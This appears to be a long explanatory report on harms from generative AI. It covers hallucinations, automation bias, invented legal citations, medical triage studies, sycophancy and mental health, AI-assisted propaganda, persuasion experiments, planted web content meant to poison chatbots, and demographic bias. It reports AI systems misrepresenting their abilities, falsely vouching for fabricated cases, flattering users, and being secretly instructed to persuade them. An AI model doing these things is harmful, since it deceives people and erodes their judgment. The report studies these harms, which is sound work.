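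The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, had a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This widely reported figure probably measures how often the model misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than how often it makes errors about the world. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives both numbers as results of an internal test. The accompanying text describes a test in which Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which matches the ratio of the two figures. Such a test would count a chatbot's false claim that it can open a file, but not a wrong date for a battle.

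OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI reran conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, and found that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it deliberately chose conversations that tend to cause hallucinations. This choice may also exaggerate the improvement, because a new model that made just as many mistakes overall, but on different questions, could still look better on the questions that older models got wrong.

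## What happens to people who rely on wrong or flattering answers?

A wrong answer from a chatbot usually looks just like a right one. The woman who asked about ibuprofen would get the same well-organised paragraph whether or not the dose in it was correct. To find an error, she would have to read the leaflet or ring a pharmacist, which she had hoped to avoid by asking the chatbot. If she doesn't check, she could take a harmful dose.

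### Why people accept the answer

Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated systems too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

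In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave tested the same tendency with a chatbot, giving 1,372 people questions whose obvious answer is wrong. A well-known example is how long 100 machines need to make 100 parts if 5 machines make 5 parts in 5 minutes. (The answer is 5 minutes, but 100 comes to mind first.) Participants could consult a chatbot with hidden instructions to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one. Their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people without a chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also made people more confident, even after errors.

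In one of the experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot followed its correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. Paying people for correct answers and telling them immediately whether they were right raised the share of wrong advice they rejected from 20% to 42%, PsyPost reports.

Some of this reliance may be reasonable if the tool is usually right. Another group of researchers therefore chose a model that usually answered their questions wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, people's accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it, and the share willing to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3%. People used to better chatbots might still have expected this one to be reliable.

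However, people do not always defer to machines. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested cadets at the US military academy at West Point and members of the public on identifying aircraft. The rates of automation bias were 3.9% among the cadets and 9.0% among the public, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. Shaw and Nave's figure of 79.8% may be higher partly because it covers only questions on which people chose to consult the chatbot, and people who choose to ask are presumably more willing to believe the answer.

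Checking a tool's answers can also use up the hours it saved, as Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points out. Suppose a tool invents one reference in a hundred. Someone who checks ten references has about a 90% chance of finding no fakes, and may well stop checking. But a document with 40 references from the same tool has about a 33% chance of containing at least one fake.

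### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions in cases where generative AI produced fake citations or other invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

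*Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca in New York over an injury from a serving cart, and Avianca argued that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. He then asked for court decisions supporting this argument, and ChatGPT made some up. Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so a colleague signed the brief without checking the cases.

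Avianca's lawyers could not find the decisions, and Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and got the answer that it was, and that he could find it in the standard legal databases. The lawyers then filed extracts from the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and said the matter would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem early.

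Such filings have continued despite three years of publicity, though they may have become less common. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the drop mostly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

The counts for the latest quarters may still rise. In May, Fortune (2026) reported 1,459 cases in the database, so Charlotin added 875 in the next six months. The quarterly figures would account for only about 670 of those, which suggests that he keeps finding older cases. But courts are probably receiving far more AI-assisted documents than before. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from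 almost none in 2022. That estimate depends on careful calibration, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints under different settings. If both trends are real, the rate of invented cases per AI-assisted filing has fallen faster than the total.

Many people who represent themselves cannot afford a lawyer or a subscription to a legal database, and they may never have heard of Mata. Lawyers have less excuse, and their penalties vary widely. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered him to take a three-hour course and still granted part of his motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). In a Massachusetts case described in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*, the judge barred a lawyer from representing his clients and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

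Some lawyers may have relied on AI answers without setting out to use a chatbot. In Britain, a senior crown prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court, apparently after an internet search produced an AI answer. Two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory", according to a *Guardian* report quoted in guestposter's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

Policies and training do not reliably keep people from using wrong AI answers. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee at a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. When he learned that quotations in his filing were not real, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally.

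The cases he cited were real, and errors of this kind are harder to catch. A free tool can now check whether a cited case exists, but someone still has to read the decision to see whether it supports the argument. An American appeals court observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or misstatements of law, as Calvert notes in *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026). Charlotin's figures could therefore have fallen partly because judges and opponents have not noticed some errors.

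### Medical advice and the Oxford study

Medical knowledge alone does not make a chatbot useful to a patient. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

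The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each participant handled up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

| Named at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
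|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about the course of action 56.3% of the time on average. The people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

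The first problem was that people often left out important information. This happened in the opening message of 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, and participants added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. Small differences in wording also changed the models' answers. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar terms, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

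The second loss came when participants chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were relevant, so they were barely better than chance at picking the good suggestions. One participant explained a decision by saying "the AI seemed pretty confident".

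Participants were not ill, so someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully or read the reply more carefully. The models are also old, since the experiment ran from August to October 2024. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical tests but did not know whether people using them would do better.

Newer evidence suggests that designers can reduce the first loss. For *SymptomAI* (2026), Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot. Four versions interviewed users as a doctor would before listing possible diagnoses, and these were about 28% more accurate on average than the fifth, which let the user lead. But the researchers measured only whether the chatbot's list included the right diagnosis, not whether users picked it out or sought the right care,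 which is where the second loss occurred in the Oxford study.

Tests of recent products that didn't involve patients give mixed results. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a health service that OpenAI had launched that January. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), objects that the test made the model choose a single letter, which patients never ask it to do. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, November 2026) reported that models underestimated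 urgency less often on high-risk questions about breathing problems, with rates of 8% for ChatGPT-5.5, 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1.

The models' stated confidence is little help in spotting such mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 emergencies that chatbots rated as less urgent than they were, all with high stated confidence.

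### An airline and a government report

A business that puts a chatbot on its website may have to pay for the chatbot's mistakes. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, a Canadian whose grandmother had died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada then refused the claim because, according to another page of its website, passengers could not apply after travelling.

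Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a company's website against another. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and given when Moffatt used it, it may not have been generative AI, but the reasoning applies equally to newer systems. In 2026 a German court took a similar view of Google's AI search summaries, rejecting the defence that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly, according to *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026).

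In 2025 the Australian government published a report by the consulting firm Deloitte with errors that neither the firm nor the responsible department had caught. The government had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system that helps it penalise welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and refunded the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the findings and recommendations had not changed.

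### Delusions, suicide and long conversations

Flattering answers can do harm even when they contain no factual errors. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the flattering replies as better.

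These effects appeared in brief exchanges with ordinary volunteers. In a long conversation with someone who is mentally ill, each agreeing reply could make the next more likely, because the system sends earlier messages back to the model with each new one. If a user says that strangers are sending him coded signals and the model agrees, that agreement becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next reply. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

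Two months later, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so these shares equaled roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and count. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to these crises. Among 800 million people, many would be in crisis in any week without ChatGPT, and some turn to it because they are already unwell.

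The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis. Clinical evidence is limited but fits this concern. He and his colleagues later searched the health records of almost 54,000 psychiatric patients and found a few dozen whose notes suggested that chatbot use had harmed them, often by reinforcing delusions. Such notes can show that a patient's delusions worsened during heavy chatbot use, but not that the chatbot was responsible. Mania, for example, can itself make a person write for hours at night. The search would also have missed any patient whose doctor never asked about chatbots.

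Lawsuits contain the most detailed accounts, but they present one side's allegations. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards. Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, some of them about adults who developed delusions. Courts can use the chat records to establish what ChatGPT wrote, but it is much harder to establish what would have happened without it. ChatGPT's replies may have been dangerous whatever the courts decide about cause.

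Controlled trials could answer more of these questions, but researchers have mostly used them to study milder problems. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have led to heavy use.

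The best evidence of benefit comes from a chatbot built for treatment. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, much more than among people on a waiting list. Staff watched the conversations and could step in if a message was unsafe. The trial shows that a supervised chatbot can help some patients, but it did not test whether an ordinary chatbot is safe to use without supervision.

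## How much has generative AI added to deliberate disinformation?

To influence people with a false story, a propagandist has to produce it, get it in front of them and make them believe it. Generative AI clearly makes production cheaper, but it is much less certain how much it helps propagandists reach people and change their minds. Propagandists did all of this long before generative AI, so its effect should be judged by how much it adds to the older methods.

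### Cheaper propaganda

The Russian-linked website DCWeekly provides an unusually direct comparison of disinformation before and after the adoption of AI. The site posed as an American news outlet, and in September 2023 it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from elsewhere. Morgan Wack and colleagues found in a 2025 study that the site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones, so AI seems to have increased the site's output without making each article more convincing. Because participants were given the articles, the survey could not measure how many people would have found them on their own.

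In October 2026, OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation in Latin America, as Antoniuk reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Much of what the organisation published was research done by local recruits who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators also used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Some of the campaign's falsehoods reached enough people that fact-checkers examined them and officials publicly denied them.

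The scheme that reached furthest relied on an old trick, impersonating officials. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators wrote that they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Polish news outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, which is how OpenAI learned of the scheme. In those reports, they also took credit for events they had not caused.

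The Iranian campaign relied more on AI. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. The operators also generated social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled a few years ago to write English good enough for legitimate outlets. The better writing also helped with distribution, because it persuaded editors to publish the articles in outlets that already had an audience.

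Otherwise, distribution remains the main obstacle. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, told Michigan Public (2024) that operators with no credible way to reach people would struggle however much they produced. Graphika, a company that tracks online manipulation, describes in its report *Cheap Tricks* operations that mass-produce poor content and get minimal engagement.

OpenAI's account is limited evidence. The company sees only what people do with its own products, and a propagandist who runs an open-weight model leaves no record with any developer. The propagandists it catches may also be the careless ones. OpenAI also has an interest in some of these cases, including one about data centres, which it needs in large numbers. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes accounts probably based in China that posted comments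 blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The accounts were deceptive about who was behind them, but the effect of data centres on bills is a subject of real debate.

### AI-made advertisements in the 2026 midterms

In the American midterm elections of November 2026, most of the well-documented fakes came from domestic campaigns that signed their advertisements, not from foreign agents. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 advertisements with AI-generated material, most of which did not disclose it, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* finding that Republican campaigns and their allies produced more than 80% of such advertisements. Some showed Democratic candidates beside polarising figures from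 their own party, such as Hillary Clinton. Others featured defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card, according to Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026). No federal law regulates AI in political advertising, as Dale Leal notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026).

These totals may include advertisements that use AI for a background or a cartoon without faking anyone's words or actions, so they are not a count of deepfakes. The $137 million is also a poor guide to the price of making fakes, because most of it presumably paid for airtime, which costs the same whether a film crew or a model made the pictures.

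The Republicans lost heavily. James Talarico, one of the candidates deepfakes targeted most, won the Texas Senate race, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026). A party can therefore use far more AI-made advertising than its opponents and still lose badly. The results are weak evidence that the advertisements had no effect, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without them.

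### Chatbots against champion debaters

Chatbots can change people's minds in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political subject.

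The human persuaders had good reason to try hard. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the policies they argued about, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. After they lost, 43 of them returned for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with control (points out of 100) |
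|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

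The models seem to have won simply by writing more. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly human length and speed, the models did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

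This suggests that the same technique would work for falsehoods, and a more direct test supports that. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models discuss a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. They were much less effective at promoting the theory when told to use only accurate information, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote it. These safeguards protect people who use mainstream chatbots, but they do not stop a propagandist who writes the instructions and has stripped the safety training from an open-weight model.

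Most of the persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, and among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These experiments pay people to have a political conversation, but ordinary users of a chatbot mostly talk about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens in more normal use. They built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in three American states. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups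 for the next eight weeks:

- The covert group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against each person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.
- The control group used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The open-persuasion group also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey each person had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

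The researchers then treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument moved the result by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, compared with 21 points for one open conversation.

The 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true effect could be zero. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was about a tenth the size of the open effect and only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

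Covert persuasion was weak partly because it rarely happened. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen, but 40% of the group still never saw a mention. When the chatbot raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in an open conversation. However, people who received more covert arguments were not noticeably more persuaded.

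The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. A covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey, and the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how much persuasion can fade. Timing probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though. The covert effect was larger among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject in the previous 24 hours, but it was still less than a third of the open one.

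The effect on an election depends on how many people each method reaches. Suppose 4 million opponents of a ballot proposal all use the same chatbot. If 1% of them have an open conversation with it about the proposal and the 21-point effect applies, the proposal gains 8,400 votes. If the company behind the chatbot covertly promotes the proposal to all 4 million, a 1-point effect gains 40,000. The weaker method could therefore matter more in a close vote, although the 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a range from a loss of 64,000 votes to a gain of 148,000.

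A company could try to increase the effect by raising politics more often, but users might notice. Grok's claims about "white genocide" quickly became a scandal when they turned up in answers about baseball. Even in this restrained experiment, the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it. But the participants knew they were in a study, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users.

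### Propaganda planted for chatbots to find

A foreign government can try to influence chatbots without access to their instructions by publishing pages for them to find through search or for developers to collect as training data. The best-known suspected example is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but its sites had few human visitors, so researchers at the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested that the articles were meant for machines.

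In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from the network in about a third of 450 responses. Only 56 of the 450 responses (12%) linked to the network's own pages. Because the network mostly copies other sources, the chatbots could have picked up the same Russian propaganda elsewhere, so the audit doesn't show that the network was usually the reason they repeated it.

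Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much less alarming result in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* later that year. Of 416 responses from four chatbots, 5% repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, in most cases with a warning that the claims were disputed or unverified. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions that reliable outlets had not covered, gaps the researchers call "data voids". This is consistent with Wack's finding, described in an earlier section, that chatbots do worse when reliable sources are scarce.

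The two results differ largely because of the questions asked. NewsGuard selected false stories that the network was spreading and wrote some prompts to get around safeguards. The later study used only 13 questions, too few for a precise rate. The second explanation seems better supported, but the danger remains because a propagandist can create a data void on purpose. If someone invents a bribery scandal about the mayor of a small town, no reliable outlet will have written about it, and for a few days the invented story may be all a chatbot can find.

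Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, reported in September 2026 that it had asked six chatbots for news from RT, Sputnik and other Russian outlets that the European Union has sanctioned. Three gave full summaries with links and quotations, sometimes after finding pages that mentioned the sanctions (Poukhli, 2026, *AI chatbots serve up content from Russia’s sanctioned state-run outlets, RSF finds*). The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) names three of the chatbots in its headline. The test shows that people can use chatbots to get around the European ban, but it gives little evidence of how often chatbots mislead people, because the testers asked for these outlets by name.

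State media can also influence a model without anyone targeting chatbots. In a study in *Nature*, Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues found text from China's state-coordinated media in a large public collection of training data. When they trained an open-weight model further on this kind of text, its answers became more favourable to the Chinese government. Commercial chatbots also described that government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and the researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little press freedom. The training experiment is good evidence that state media can change a model's answers. The differences between languages are harder to interpret, because censorship and self-censorship also affect what ordinary people write online.

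If this explanation is right, a government that controls most of the text in a language has an advantage over the Pravda network. Its version of events can become the most common one in the training data, and people who read only that language will have few other sources to check a chatbot's answer against.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Liars can benefit from deepfakes without making any, because real evidence becomes easier to dismiss as fake as the public learns how good fakes are. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that AI had created the crowd in a photograph of a Kamala Harris rally, although thousands of people had attended. A year later, he blamed AI for a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window, after his own press team had indicated that the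 video was real. He added that he might blame AI if something really bad happened.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic in survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read about a real political scandal or watched a video of it, then read a response from the politician. When participants had read about the scandal, politicians who falsely called the story misinformation kept more support than those who did not respond. The tactic mostly failed when participants had seen a video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video became common, so video may no longer offer the same protection.

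This harm would be hard to record in incident databases because it can occur without anyone using an AI system. Better detection tools, covered in a later section, could help prove that a recording is real, but only to people who trust the tools.

### Are the fears overblown?

Before the 2024 American presidential election, experts warned that AI could flood voters with deepfakes. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) recalls that it was supposed to be the "first AI election", and then argues for worrying about 2026. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier had already argued in 2023 that such fears were overblown. They wrote that false content was plentiful before AI, but most people see little of it, and those who consume a lot usually seek it out. More supply should therefore make little difference when demand is limited and attention is scarce.

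Newer evidence mostly supports them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with AI and about $100 with traditional campaigning. The saving would be far greater if writing were the main expense, because AI can write text for almost nothing. He also describes a British experiment with more than 42,000 people in which tailoring arguments to the individual added little, which weakens the fear of propaganda customised for every voter. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if AI were as persuasive outside experiments as in them, its effects should be visible by now, and he finds no evidence of such effects.

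But such effects would be hard to see. A half-point shift in one state's vote would be lost among the other influences on an election, and a successful covert campaign would by definition go unnoticed. People who expect larger effects also base their case mainly on future uses of AI. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns have reportedly begun using AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Campaigns could run millions of these without hiring anyone. More people may also start asking chatbots about politics, so AI could persuade them without anyone having to contact them first.

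So far, few people discuss elections with chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, a little over a month before the midterms. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude, and about 0.01% included a request for advice on how to vote. If those shares rise substantially, experiments on chatbot persuasion will become a better guide to real elections. Outsiders could check mainstream chatbots for covert persuasion by asking them the same questions every week and comparing the answers. This wouldn't work for a campaign that sends private messages from its own copy of an open-weight model.

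## Whom do biased outputs disadvantage, and by how much?

Bias is harder to notice than a false statement, because each answer can look reasonable on its own. If a chatbot advises a woman to ask for a $68,000 salary, she cannot tell that it would have advised a man with the same record to ask for $70,000.

Biased outputs can stereotype or demean a group, as when an image generator draws every engineer as a man. They can also lead to unequal decisions, for example about who gets an interview. A system can also serve some users worse than others, for example by making more mistakes in Yoruba than in Spanish. Each harm needs its own test, because a model that describes a group favorably can still suggest worse jobs for its members.

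### How bias gets into a system

Much of this bias comes from training data, which can distort the world. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) covers nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites such as Google, Wikipedia and YouTube. Women looked younger than men across occupations, and the gap was widest for jobs with high pay and status, although the US census shows no systematic age difference between working women and men. Nine language models trained on internet text had also learned to link women with youth.

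Gaps in training data also contribute to bias. African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, has over 30 million speakers. Yet Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, cite research that found it in only 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. One reason is that developers' automated filters for poor-quality or toxic text remove a disproportionate share of writing in the dialect.

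Post-training removes some of a model's prejudice but hides some of it. People who rate a model's answers readily mark down openly racist ones, so the model learns not to write them. Raters are much less likely to notice that the model suggests slightly worse jobs to people who write in a certain way, because no single suggestion looks wrong.

Developers also add corrections, such as instructions to show a variety of people, but the system may apply them where they make no sense, or may favour the group the developer wanted to protect.

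### Paired tests and the four-fifths guideline

In a paired test, researchers prepare two documents that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's name, and compare the responses. Economists developed the method to study employers. In a 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up CVs. CVs with names typical of White Americans got 50% more callbacks than those with names typical of Black Americans, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). A later experiment at 108 large American companies found a gap of 1.6 points within the same employer.

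Models are easier to test than employers because researchers can give them thousands of invented CVs in a day. But a name hints at education, income and citizenship as well as race, so even a clear result may not be a response to race alone.

The size of a bias can be expressed as a gap in percentage points or as the ratio between two groups' selection rates, which American regulators have used. Suppose a screening tool invites 45 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women to an interview. The ratio is 30/45, or 0.67. Under US guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a sign, though not proof, that a selection method discriminates.

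The percentage-point gap and the ratio can give very different impressions. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the callback rates were roughly 6.5% and 9.7%, which also gives a ratio of 0.67. When few applicants succeed, a gap of 3 points can therefore be as serious, measured by the ratio, as a gap of 15 points when more succeed.

### Dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) ran a paired test that never mentioned race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and a standard English version of each. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its partner began "I am so happy". The researchers asked 12 versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4, to describe the writer, match them to a job or judge them in an imaginary trial. They also ran the test with unmatched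 tweets and got similar results.

The models linked African American English with less prestigious jobs. When a tweet was the only evidence about an unspecified crime, they convicted 68.7% of writers who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. In hypothetical cases where the writer had committed murder, they sentenced 27.7% of the African American English writers to death, compared with 22.8% of the standard English writers.

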